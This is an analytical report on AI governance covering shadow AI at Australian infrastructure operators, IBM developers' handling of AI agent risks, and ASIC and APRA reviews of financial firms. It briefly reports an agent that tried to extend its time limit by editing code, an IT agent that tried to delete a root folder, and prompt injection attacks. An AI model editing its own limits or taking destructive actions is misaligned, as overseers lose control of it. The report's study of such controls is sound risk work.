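Australian law requires operators of many essential services to maintain a risk management programme. The Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to enhance the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program Rules* describes this as a principles-based approach in which operators identify the material risks to their own assets and minimise or eliminate them "as far as reasonably practicable". They choose most of the methods and attest to their own compliance. The board must approve an annual report, according to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force.

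Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that such regulation works only if operators can see their risky activities, attribute them to someone and produce evidence of their controls. The water utility could accurately describe its approved systems, document the controls on each and get its board's approval, while engineers pasted pump settings into chatbots every week. Its report would be accurate but would give readers the wrong idea of how the utility uses AI.

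This is a good argument, but the researchers reached it partly by inference, without examining any operator's risk programme or comparing one with what staff did. The main problem is that the operator both decides which risks are material and reports on how it manages them, so a risk it doesn't know about is missing from both the assessment and the report. The operator's freedom to choose its methods matters less. A detailed rule about every approved system would also miss an unapproved chatbot, whereas a broad duty to manage material risks covers it at least in principle.

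Government documents suggest that operators have trouble with new risks in general. An analysis by Australia's Office of Impact Analysis (2026) lists "a lack of structured assessment of emerging risks" among the gaps in current practice. In *Independent review of the SOCI Act*, a note on a 2026 review of the legislation, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin tells boards to move from documentary compliance to assurance they can demonstrate in operations.

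New rules took effect on 10 June 2026, after the interviews ended. For operators in energy, water, freight and parts of communications, the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program* lists the deployment and use of "advanced, novel and emerging technology" as material risks. Existing operators have until 10 June 2027 to address them. This technology includes AI, according to techpartner.news' *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules*. It is less clear that it includes shadow AI, because the earlier consultation paper referred to technology that operators deploy and technology that attackers use against them, neither of which describes an engineer's private chatbot account.

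The government directed federal bodies to block products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and all 27 organisations in the study did so. DeepSeek was the only AI system they all blocked. A similar instruction might not work for chatbots as a whole, because blocking one product is easy when staff have several others to choose from.

### Five frameworks rated on shadow AI

In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) looked for the same gap in the text of the frameworks. Their study is a desk analysis, without interviews or case studies. They used existing literature to list ten ways in which AI can cause cybersecurity governance to fail in public bodies, then checked five frameworks for provisions on each. They rated each framework's coverage as "full" if it had explicit controls or accountability structures, "partial"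 if it had general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "none" if they found nothing relevant.

| Cause of failure | NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | COBIT 2019 (IT governance) | NIST AI framework | ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shadow AI** | **None** | **None** | **None** | **None** | **None** |
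| Staff adopt AI faster than rules change | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| No unit is responsible for staff use of AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| No policy for buying AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Security teams too small for the workload | Partial | None | None | None | None |
| Too many security alerts | None | None | None | None | None |
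| Exposure through suppliers | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Data sent to other jurisdictions | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Decisions that nobody can explain | None | None | None | Full | Full |
| Staff know too little about AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The row for shadow AI is consistent with what the Australian interviewees described, but its rating of "none" looks too harsh by the paper's own definitions. ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls for preventing data leakage and filtering web access, which are close to what several of the operators used against shadow AI. An organisation would have to adapt these controls, which meets Salahuddin and colleagues' definition of "partial".

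There are also reasons for caution about other ratings. The paper's text says that none of the five frameworks addresses the lack of a responsible unit, but its table rates all five "partial" on this. The NIST AI framework's "full" rating for explaining decisions is based on an "Explain function", which is not one of the framework's four functions. The paper describes the ratings as analytical judgements and sets out plans to test the typology with expert interviews and case studies.

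At least one framework outside the five mentions the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for personnel security* (2025) says organisations should advise staff not to post work information to unauthorised online services, and names AI tools among the services that need particular care. The directorate last updated the control itself in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released. Organisations that follow these guidelines already have a rule against what the engineer did, so their difficulty is getting staff to obey it.

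### What managers can know about hidden use

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues chose to interview senior leaders because leaders could describe controls and responsibilities across a whole organisation. Leaders were a good source on those subjects but a poor one on the use of unapproved tools, which staff have reasons to hide from them. The researchers acknowledge that they may have under-represented frontline practice. They think that interviewing people in different roles and sectors helps, but executives in other roles or sectors are no more likely to know what their staff paste into unapproved tools.

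Employees' own answers suggest that managers may miss much of the unapproved use. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 48% of Australian employees who used AI admitted breaking company policies with it, and 60% admitted hiding their use. Only 30% said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. The survey covered all kinds of work and took place about a year before the interviews, so the figures for infrastructure staff in 2026 could differ. It also found that 49% of employees regularly used AI at work, approved or not. The interviewee's guess of 80 or 90% therefore looks rather high, which suggests that managers who cannot see AI use can overestimate it as well as underestimate it.

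The interviews are still good evidence that shadow AI exists at most of these organisations. Managers have little reason to invent it, and some had logs of the uploads. Their reports that something did not happen are much weaker evidence, because managers don't always know what staff are doing. Some interviewees learned that staff were building their own systems to search internal documents only when the builders wanted to share them. Interviewees also said they had seen no unapproved AI agents. But if each organisation had a one in four chance of containing such an agent, and its managers a one in ten chance of knowing about it if it did, the chance that none of the 27 would report one is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%.

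That finding may also be out of date. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a shift from chatbots in a browser to agents that run on employees' computers with the employees' permissions. Such agents are harder to detect because they can look much like ordinary programs that run commands and contact outside services.

The interview questions may also have shaped the list of risks. Interviewers gave participants six risks to rank, including data breaches, unreliable suppliers and legal exposure, and similar risks appear among the findings. The paper doesn't report the rankings or how many organisations raised each theme.

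Researchers can learn more about hidden AI use by interviewing the people who hide it. In *“Game Changer” or “Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance”?* (2025), blind and low-vision software professionals described secretly using generative AI where their employers had banned it, in some cases on a personal laptop. They had an unusually strong reason to take the risk, since the tools helped them keep pace with sighted colleagues. One participant, who sometimes supervised other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to others' use and expected to continue, so executives further up might never hear of it.

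## How developers at IBM handle the risks of AI agents

Managers at the Australian operators had seen no unapproved AI agents, but companies already build approved ones that answer customers, fix computer systems and handle bank transactions. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, June 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers about the risks of the agents they were building and how they handled those risks.

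### Recruitment and the list of risks

The developers came from different product teams. Seven built agents for customer support, seven for IT and six for corporate services, while four worked on products for banking and finance. All 35 had dealt with the risks of agents, so they were probably more aware of those risks than most developers.

Before the interview, each developer chose the three of eight principles, such as fairness or accountability, that were most concerning for their product. They then rated how relevant the risks under those principles were. The full list had 22 risks from IBM's catalogue, which, according to *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), many of IBM's business customers also use. The researchers randomly selected five of the risks each developer had rated relevant and asked the developer to rank them.

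The interviews lasted about an hour and had three parts. Developers recalled recent team discussions about risk, ranked their five risks and explained the order, then drew a diagram of one risk they had tried to reduce. Hao-Ping Lee, the first author, did all the interviews while working at IBM Research, so developers may have been careful about criticising their employer to a colleague. The three people who coded the transcripts were IBM employees, but co-authors from outside the company helped to settle the themes.

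### What worried the developers

| Concern | Developers (of 35) | Why agents make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 19 | A mistake early in a task affects later steps |
| Actions nobody can explain or trace | 16 | Clients in regulated industries want a record of every step |
| Leaks of personal or company information | 14 | Agents pass data to tools and other systems |
| Attacks on connected systems, or damage to them | 10 | Agents can change or delete things |
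| Breaking the agent's own rules | 8 | The rules are often just instructions in a prompt |
| Results nobody can reproduce | 8 | Agents may choose a different plan each time |
| Unclear responsibility for actions | 8 | Several teams build the parts of one agent |
| Errors that build up across components | 7 | More models and tools can fail |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 | Each extra step takes time |
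| Unauthorised use | 3 | An attacker could take over the agent and its permissions |

One developer wanted an IT agent to score at least 80%, because below that it would do more harm than good. This is a demanding target for long tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and errors at each step are independent, the agent needs to be about 97.8% accurate per step to complete 80% of its tasks. At 95% per step, it would complete only 60%.

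IBM's catalogue did not fully cover three of the ten concerns: rule-breaking, compounding errors and compounding delays. A firm that used the catalogue as its only checklist could therefore miss them.

### Which risks came first

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put risks to the product and the business ahead of wider harms such as job losses and threats to users' privacy, but the rankings in their study only partly support this.

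Thirteen of the 35 developers ranked a leak of confidential information first. Only 16 had such a leak among their five risks, and about five of those 16 would have ranked one first by chance. The catalogue's definition covers both trade secrets and personal data, so a high ranking could reflect concern for clients, the public or both. One developer gave it priority because clients always worry about sharing personal details with outside tools.

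There is little evidence on how developers viewed job losses. Only three chose the principle that includes them, and only one of the 33 was given job losses among the five risks to rank, placing them fourth. The developers' choice of principles suggests that wider social effects were not their main concern, but they could choose only three of the eight.

Two developers chose fairness as a principle, and both ranked discriminatory actions last. Fairness should concern a bank or insurer more, because an agent that deals with borrowers has plenty of opportunity to discriminate, whereas one that restarts servers may have little. Maintenance, which means keeping an agent's many components up to date and correcting faults, also ranked low. Six of the ten developers who ranked it put it last, although customers depend on suppliers to do it.

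### What drove the order

Developers mostly judged a risk by what it would do to their product. Fourteen considered whether it would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, and 12 how serious a failure in live use would be. Eleven considered the legal or financial consequences of breaking rules such as the EU AI Act. Nine asked whether the risk mattered to clients or to current business goals.

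The developers also considered how hard a risk would be to fix. Some moved a risk up the list because nobody fully understood how to prevent it, and moved another down because the fix looked easy. This makes sense for deciding what to research next, but a risk register has to record how much danger exists today, and an easily fixed fault can do serious harm until someone fixes it.

Fixes were often delayed. Twenty-two developers said controls added engineering work, 12 said controls could make the agent less useful, and 10 said controls competed with business priorities. Fifteen described risks that were in other teams' components or that they saw as outside their own job. One team relied on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners did not consider a priority, so the team had to look for a workaround.

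### How bow-tie analysis works

Developers drew a diagram called a bow-tie. Engineers first developed it for safety cases in the oil and gas industry, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*. Lee and colleagues cite the account of the method in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), which uses the example of a factory that makes a faulty product.

The faulty product goes in the centre. The factory lists possible causes on the left, such as a worker picking up the wrong material. It writes a preventive control between each cause and the centre, such as labels on the materials. It lists consequences on the right, such as unhappy customers, with protective controls that limit the damage, such as inspecting products before they leave the warehouse. More elaborate versions also record what could make a control fail, such as labels falling off.

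The method shows where controls are missing. If the factory has written five controls on the left and none on the right, it has no plan for when a faulty product gets through.

The example bow-tie below is about an AI agent that deletes the wrong files. The risk is realistic, because a cybersecurity team caught one developer's IT agent trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains all the other folders on a system. The bow-tie combines causes, consequences and controls that several developers described in the IBM interviews, so it is not any one team's diagram.

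| Side of the bow-tie | Cause or consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A user makes a vague request | Rewrite it as specific steps |
| Left | An attacker gives the agent a malicious instruction | Filter instructions and uploaded files |
| Left | The agent chooses the wrong action | Have a second AI model check it, then ask the user to confirm |
| **Centre** | **The agent deletes files it should have kept** | |
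| Right | The files are gone | Make deletions reversible |
| Right | The agent continues deleting | Stop it after a set number of attempts |
| Right | Nobody knows what happened | Record every step |

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions a month and ten are wrong. The second model catches 80% of the wrong ones, which leaves two. If the user independently catches 80% of those, an average of 0.4 wrong deletions a month get through. But users who know that a model has already checked the request may look less carefully. If they catch only 20% of what the model missed, 1.6 get through, four times as many, even though the bow-tie diagram is the same in both cases.

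Koessler and Schuett warn that the bow-tie method ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that bow-ties trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and can miss dangers that arise from how the parts interact. For example, one agent might copy files to an archive and delete the originals, while another empties the archive to save space. The files are lost even though both agents work as designed. For problems like this, Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow-tie and then using system-theoretic process analysis, a slower method that maps who or what controls each part of a system and how those controls could fail together.

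### Controls that make agents less agentic

The most common control, which 15 developers described, was to fix some of the agent's steps, responses or output formats in advance. Fourteen checked the agent's work, often with another AI model, and 14 used ordinary software practices such as testing and backups. Eight limited which tools an agent could use or how it could use them.

Only seven of the 35 IBM developers described asking users to confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions, whereas McGee found human oversight at all eight UK financial firms that used AI. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because each developer drew a bow-tie diagram for only one risk, and the other 28 may have used human approval for risks they did not draw.

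Many of these controls work by restricting the abilities that make an agent useful. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, which made the product more adaptable but its results harder to repeat. That agent now followed a "predefined workflow". Another developer said that the more a team limits an agent's tools, the less valuable the agent becomes. A regulated firm may still be better off buying a less autonomous agent, because validators can test a fixed sequence of steps much as they test other software, which lets the firm keep more of its existing framework.

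Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, in many cases because the controls also used language models. One pointed out that a second unpredictable system is another thing that can fail. Rules in a prompt have a similar problem, because the agent may not follow them. An agent told never to send sales data to a search engine can still do it, unless the surrounding software blocks that combination of tools and the agent finds no way around the block. A framework that records only whether an agent has access controls would treat a product that relies on the prompt the same as one that has the software block.

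Three of the IBM developers used time or budget limits, but even limits in software are reliable only if the agent has no permission to change them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test by Sakana AI, a software company, of an agent that automated scientific research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to extend it by editing the code.

Developers also struggled to tell whether their controls worked. Ten lacked good ways to assess risk. The developer of a legal and compliance agent said there was almost no way to call an answer correct or incorrect. Others could not get enough realistic examples from clients, or doubted that standard tests resembled live use.

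### What the study leaves open about IBM's framework

IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools at the time of the interviews. Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered the risks of agents, so the study cannot show whether IBM's framework was adequate.

According to IBM's 2023 description, the framework reaches product teams through trained staff in each business unit, who act as the first contact for ethical concerns and pass difficult cases to the board. The board also published a white paper on the risks of agents, which appeared in German as *KI-Agenten* (2025). David Piorkowski, a co-author of the study, contributed to it.

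Nine developers nevertheless said that agents were too new for established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities to exist. One described having "zero resources available". Perhaps this developer did not know about IBM's guidance, in which case IBM would need to communicate it better, or found it too general to use, in which case IBM would need to improve it. Researchers could find out by asking developers whether they had used the board's material and by looking at the cases developers had referred to the board.

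### Why builders and risk officers disagree

Lee and colleagues did not interview any risk officers, so any comparison between them and developers is partly inference. But the two groups have different jobs, which gives them good reasons to rank the same risks differently.

Suppose a new version of an agent cuts the error rate in refund decisions from 3% to 0.5%. Its developer may reasonably move on to making it faster. But a bank that uses the agent for 200,000 requests a month still makes 1,000 wrong decisions a month, and its risk officer has to work out which customers are affected and whether the complaints team can cope.

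Developers also see a smaller part of the system. One who worked on a banking product said that regulation was "not really my concern" and that the organisation was responsible when results could not be reproduced. This division of labour works if someone else has accepted the responsibility. But under the three lines of defence, the people who run an activity own its risk, and they may be relying on developers who think they have no responsibility for it.

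Poor communication probably widens the gap. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey about the AI tools developers want, one respondent described a security review with a hundred questions, and another complained that security staff never left clear steps. Without usable instructions, developers rely on their own judgement, which varies. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) reports that 25 AI developers in Europe agreed surprisingly little about which privacy risks were most pressing, even when they had similar experience. A bank therefore can't assume that another supplier's developers would rank risks as IBM's did.

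### What a regulated firm can ask its supplier

IBM markets agents and governance tools to other companies, and IBM (2025) is a white paper on agents aimed at financial firms. The interviews with IBM's developers therefore provide little evidence about how banks or hospitals manage risk. They matter to these organisations mainly because an organisation that buys an agent also takes on the risks its developers gave lower priority and left for later.

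Senior technology staff seem aware of the problem. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells products that it says increase control, so it had an interest in that result.

Passi and Singh, who studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, recommend that organisations using agents insist on access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. The IBM interviews suggest more specific questions a buyer could ask: which of the agent's rules are only instructions in a prompt, which of its checks depend on another AI model, and which of its actions nobody can undo. US banks may have to work out such questions themselves, since the 2026 supervisory guidance on model risk does not cover agentic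 AI.

Contracts become more important when agents from different companies work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that some controls are then beyond the reach of the organisation using the agent. If a bank's agent sends a customer's request to a supplier's agent, the bank can record what it sent and received, but it needs the supplier's records to find out what happened in between.

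The buyer also has to decide who answers for the agent's mistakes, and IBM's developers disagreed about this. One regarded the agent as a tool and would blame the office worker who used it. Another said a company would not want to fire an employee for the agent's mistake. Passi and Singh warn that users can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They also argue that more reliable agents can be harder to supervise, because people stop expecting mistakes. A bank that makes an employee responsible for an agent should therefore check that the employee can see what the agent is doing and has the time and authority to stop it.

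## What Australian regulators found inside financial firms

Nearly everyone in the interview studies could describe their organisation's controls without producing documents to prove them, but a financial regulator can ask for those documents. Two Australian regulators have done this for AI. Their findings are a useful check on what firms tell researchers, and on McGee's finding that existing frameworks were mostly adequate.

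The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) licenses firms that provide financial services or credit and polices how they treat customers. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees, focusing mainly on whether they can withstand losses and disruption.

### How a regulator's evidence differs

ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) reports a review of 23 licensed firms. ASIC sent them notices asking for a list of every use of AI that affected consumers, along with their AI strategies, policies and procedures. Where a firm had many uses, ASIC chose which ones to examine in detail, so the firm could not show only its best system. ASIC then met 12 of the firms to ask for clarification.

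In one of ASIC's cases, a firm used an AI model to predict whether people would default on credit. ASIC obtained an internal report to a senior committee, written about ten months after launch. According to the report, the developers had "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform, critical documentation was missing, and nobody could explain how the variables affected an applicant's score. An interview might not have revealed these problems, because a manager could have truthfully said that the model was stable and that its score was only one input into each decision. The firm kept using the model for several months after the report before replacing it with a simpler one. It still planned to expand its use of AI because it feared falling behind competitors.

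Some firms needed extra time to list their uses of AI for ASIC, which suspected that they had no complete inventory. Another firm required staff to enter every model in a register, but discovered while preparing its answer that some were missing. An interviewer would probably have heard about the requirement but not the missing models.

Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop". As at McGee's firms, the phrase covered quite different practices. A person might make each decision with the model's help, see only the exceptions, or test the model from time to time.

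However, firms have more reason to present themselves well to a regulator that can punish them than to an academic who promises anonymity. Very few firms mentioned biased models until ASIC asked about them specifically, and then more showed that they had considered the problem. An outsider cannot tell how much they had considered it before ASIC asked. ASIC also relied on firms' own lists of AI uses, so it would have missed any that a firm had forgotten or never known about, and it did not test whether individual models harmed customers.

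A regulator that wants an industry to improve may favour striking failures when it selects evidence to publish. ASIC doesn't name the firms in its cases, so nobody else can check them.

### ASIC's review of 624 uses of AI

ASIC counted 624 uses of AI that firms had in operation or development in December 2023, so its figures are now dated. It chose the banking, credit, insurance and financial advice firms it thought most likely to use AI, and says they do not represent their sectors. It left out trading, investment and back-office systems, which made up much of the AI in McGee's study, but included credit models, which his study lacked.

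Eleven of the 23 firms reported fewer than six uses each, while three reported more than 100 each. Those three accounted for at least 303 of the 624 uses, or almost half. Percentages of uses therefore mainly reflect a few heavy users, so the number of firms with a given policy better shows how prepared the group was.

ASIC found that 57% of the AI uses were less than two years old or still in development. Generative AI made up 5% of the uses in operation but 22% of those in development. Fourteen firms (61%) planned to increase their use of AI over the following year, and the rest planned to keep it steady. Firms mostly used AI cautiously, to help staff make decisions or work faster and rarely to deal directly with customers.

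About half of the firms had changed their risk policies or procedures to address AI. Only 12 had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or related ideas such as bias, and only 10 had anything on telling customers about AI. None appeared to have a specific way for customers to contest an AI system's output. Some pointed to their ordinary complaints process, but customers who don't know that a firm used AI are unlikely to complain about it.

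Some firms also assessed risks to themselves more carefully than risks to customers. For example, several used identity-checking models from overseas and recognised that these might miss fraud. They did not mention that a model trained mostly on people in other countries might wrongly reject some groups of Australians more often than others.

ASIC placed the firms on a spectrum with three types of governance:

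- **Latent:** the firm had not considered the governance of AI and relied entirely on its existing framework.
- **Leveraged and decentralised:** the firm had considered AI and used its existing framework, but left many decisions to individual business units, often without one executive responsible for AI overall.
- **Strategic and centralised:** the firm had an AI strategy, a committee or council for AI, reports to the board, and policies that covered each system from design to retirement.

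A latent firm and a decentralised one could have had the same written framework. ASIC distinguished them by whether the firm had thought about AI before relying on it. In some cases, ASIC could not tell whether a firm had deliberately kept its existing policies or had never reconsidered them. McGee's category of firms that kept their frameworks could include both kinds.

ASIC then compared how developed each firm's governance was with how much AI it used.

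| | Less developed governance | More developed governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant AI use** | 2 firms | 8 firms |
| **Low AI use** | 9 firms | 4 firms |

The two firms in the top left worried ASIC most. Both were relatively small, and neither used generative AI. ASIC judged the governance of the eight firms in the top right mature "relative to others", which does not mean it was adequate. ASIC also expected any gaps to widen. Of the 14 firms planning to use more AI, 13 were planning or had begun to improve their governance, and only one appeared to have done so before the expansion.

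### What APRA found at large firms

On 30 April 2026, APRA (2026) published a letter to every firm it regulates, based on a review of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025. Therese McCarthy Hockey, the APRA member who signed the letter, said in a speech that the review covered 11 "representative" firms. The letter describes them as a sample of the largest firms, so they are unlikely to represent small insurers or credit unions.

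All 11 firms were adopting AI, and many were trying it out or introducing it in software development, claims, loan applications, fraud detection and customer service. APRA concluded that governance, risk management and assurance were failing to keep pace. However, it described the weaknesses with words such as "few" and "many" instead of counts, so "few" could mean one firm or four.

**Boards.** Directors were keen on the benefits of AI, but many were still acquiring the technical knowledge to challenge management about its risks. They relied too heavily on presentations and summaries from vendors, who are poor sources on the weaknesses of their own products, and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable behaviour. APRA expects boards to know enough about AI to set a direction and question executives. It also expects them to oversee a strategy that fits the amount of risk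 the firm has decided to accept and includes triggers for action when AI does not work as expected. For instance, a bank could decide in advance that staff will process loans manually if the supplier's system is down for four hours.

**Governance and risk management.** Most firms recognised that existing prudential standards applied to AI, but few had put governance into practice. APRA saw a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology", which overlooked bias, privacy and models whose behaviour changes. Controls were weak after launch, both for monitoring models and for changing or retiring them. Retirement had hardly come up in the interview studies, but it matters because another system may still depend on the old model's scores. APRA expects:

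- policies and clear reporting lines
- an owner for each stage of a system's life
- an inventory of AI tools and uses
- human involvement in high-risk decisions
- training on the limits and misuse of AI

Assurance is the work of checking that a firm's controls work as intended. AI risks cut across security, privacy, legal and purchasing teams, but APRA found that the checks were often split between those teams. Firms also relied on point-in-time checks of samples, and few monitored their models continuously. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents, automated decisions and AI-written code.

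APRA expects firms to use recognised control frameworks and to coordinate their checks across departments. It also expects risk teams and internal auditors to be able to assess AI systems independently. Firms should assess each system before launch and throughout its life, with continuous monitoring scaled to the system's importance.

In an invented example, an insurer's AI tool sorts 1,000 claims a week and sends 1% to the wrong team. Just after the annual review, the supplier updates the tool and the error rate rises to 3%. By the next review, the tool will have misdirected about 1,040 more claims than it would have at 1%. If the insurer instead checked 200 random claims every week and investigated when it found six or more errors, it would have a 56% chance of noticing the change in the first week and a 91% chance within three weeks, assuming its checkers spot every error. At the old error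 rate, the same rule would cause a false alarm about once every 60 weeks. So sampling can work well for AI if the firm does it often enough, and APRA's criticism applies more to the long intervals than to the samples.

Some firms depended heavily on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would replace a critical supplier. Contracts often lacked specific terms on audits, model updates, incidents or changes in how the supplier handled data. When AI was built into ordinary software, it was difficult to see which underlying models and subcontractors a firm relied on. APRA expects firms to map the whole supply chain, including their suppliers' suppliers, and to get enough information to understand how models behave and change. It also expects them to plan for plausible failures and check that they could realistically switch suppliers.

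A supplier can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its technology. In June 2026, Anthropic extended access to its most advanced model to selected organisations abroad, including some in Australia. Within days, McCarthy Hockey said in the APRA speech, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign access. A bank already using the model for a critical process would have needed a fallback immediately.

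**Information security.** AI makes existing attacks faster and enables new ones, such as prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system reads. APRA found that firms had not adapted their access controls to AI agents, that AI-assisted programming was straining the checks on new code, and that some firms were too slow to fix known flaws. Staff also used AI tools outside approved controls. Many firms, like the infrastructure operators in the shadow AI study, relied on written policies or on detecting misuse afterwards, and lacked controls to prevent it.

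APRA expects tight control of privileged accounts, timely repairs, limits on AI agents, and security testing that includes AI-generated code. A firm that uses AI to support a critical operation needs a credible way to continue that operation without the AI. APRA also called for a "step change" in cyber practices because of highly capable models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

### Whether the gap narrowed

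| | ASIC | APRA |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from | December 2023, with meetings in June 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Firms | 23 of various sizes | 11 large firms |
| Uses covered | Those affecting consumers | AI across the firm, including cyber risks |
| Main concern | Harm to consumers | Losses and disruption |
| How firms used AI | Mostly cautiously, to support staff | Increasingly in important decisions and customer service |
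| State of governance | Behind AI use at two firms | Generally behind AI adoption |

The two reviews suggest that the gap did not narrow at large firms and may well have widened. The two firms that ASIC considered furthest behind were relatively small, but APRA found governance lagging at some of the country's largest institutions, which can best afford specialists. Meanwhile, firms had moved AI into more consequential work.

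This comparison is weak because the regulators may have applied different standards to different firms. APRA paid more attention to cyber security and internal audit, and might have criticised ASIC's eight mature firms just as heavily in 2023. APRA mentions bias only briefly in its letter and does not count how many firms have fairness policies, so the letter doesn't show whether more than 12 of ASIC's 23 firms would have such a policy now.

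Governance can also improve while the gap grows. If a bank reviewed 40 of its 50 AI uses in 2023 and 100 of its 200 in 2025, it did two and a half times as many reviews, but unreviewed uses rose from 10 to 100. Both regulators' findings are compatible with firms working harder than before.

The problem predated 2023 and extended beyond finance. In May 2023, Lauren Solomon and Nicholas Davis found that organisations across Australia were routinely deploying AI without clear strategies or adequate safeguards, according to the Human Technology Institute's *Corporate leaders take note* (2023).

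### Do existing standards already cover AI?

Both regulators say that firms already have a duty to manage AI risk. ASIC says licensed firms must provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", have adequate risk management systems and take responsibility for the work they outsource. These duties do not mention AI, but they apply to lending decisions whether a credit model or a loan officer makes them. Like the broad duty on infrastructure operators, they can cover new technology without an amendment.

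Joe Longo, then chair of ASIC, argued in July 2025 that regulators should not rush to add AI rules. He said in *AI* that they would have to be "bolder and more imaginative" with the powers they already had. APRA likewise said, when announcing its letter, that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage".

Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Clayton Utz, argue in *APRA's AI letter* that the letter's expectations go "materially beyond" the wording of the three main prudential standards, which cover risk management (CPS 220), operational risk (CPS 230) and information security (CPS 234). APRA now names particular attacks, such as prompt injection, and expects directors to understand AI. Supervisors can test a firm against these expectations far more easily than against a general duty to manage risk. The lawyers add that a firm is open to criticism if it extended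 its existing framework to AI without rethinking the framework's assumptions.

Law firms sell advice on letters like this one, so they have some incentive to present it as a major change. Nixon and colleagues also write that APRA tells firms what the existing standards mean for AI, which sounds more like interpreting the standards than adding to them. Whether the letter adds anything depends on the expectation. A firm cannot manage the risks of systems it doesn't know it has, so a general duty to manage risk already implies some kind of inventory. Human involvement in high-risk decisions is harder to derive from that duty, because a firm might reasonably claim that automatic limits control the risk better. If APRA ever penalised a firm solely for lacking human involvement, it could matter that the expectation came from a letter rather than a standard.

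APRA found that most firms already accepted that the standards applied to AI but still had not put governance into practice, which suggests that legal uncertainty about this was not the main obstacle. More specific expectations will do little for a firm whose auditors cannot test a language model, because that firm has to hire or train people who can.

APRA's complaint that firms treat AI as just another technology is compatible with the OCC's instruction to US bank examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank can record a faulty claims model as an operational risk and still test it every week, while testing ordinary software only at each release.

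In 2024, ASIC supported a government proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The government has since chosen to rely on existing laws, according to a February 2026 update to BABL AI's *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI* (2024). For now, Australian financial firms must therefore work from general duties and their regulators' explanations of them.

### What the regulators have done since April 2026

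Much of the follow-up has concerned cyber security. ASIC wrote to firms on 8 May urging them to strengthen their defences, as Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes. In June and July, ASIC and APRA held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations. Their August report, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), says participants saw a need to move from awareness to action. These were group discussions in front of regulators, so they are a poor guide to how prepared any one firm was.

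The August paper is more useful for its list of evidence that a firm is prepared, which includes crisis exercises, tested backups, maps of critical suppliers, and proof that the firm fixes security flaws within an acceptable time. A firm can write a recovery policy that nobody could carry out, but it will probably discover this if it tries to restore a system from backup. Regulators would get better evidence by asking for results like these than from the policies and procedures that ASIC collected for its 2024 review.

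APRA's corporate plan, reported in August, includes reviews of AI governance and of compliance with the operational risk standard (Cueto, 2026, *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk*). In November, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of its three concerns about AI had escalated (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*). APRA's 2027 stress test will be its first to model disruption caused by AI (Recamara, 2026, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*). Suppliers are a concern partly because 80 of the top 100 service providers are outside Australia (Recamara, 2026).

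None of these steps is an enforcement action against a firm for poor AI governance, so it is still unclear how strictly APRA will apply its letter. ASIC plans to review banks' use of AI and its effects on customers, with a focus on emerging uses, according to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*. If ASIC asks the banks from its first review the same questions, it could measure how far their governance has caught up.

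## US bank guidance that leaves out generative AI, and a test of the NIST framework

Australia's financial regulators hold that their existing standards already cover AI, but US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk management when they rewrote it in April 2026. The previous guidance, issued as Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7, had been the standard reference for 15 years, and banks had begun adapting its tests to language models.

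### Applying SR 11-7 to a language model

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 together in April 2011. The Federal Reserve intended it for every bank it supervised, in proportion to the bank's size and complexity. The guidance listed three core elements of validation: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis (OCC, 2011). It also called for independent people to challenge each model.

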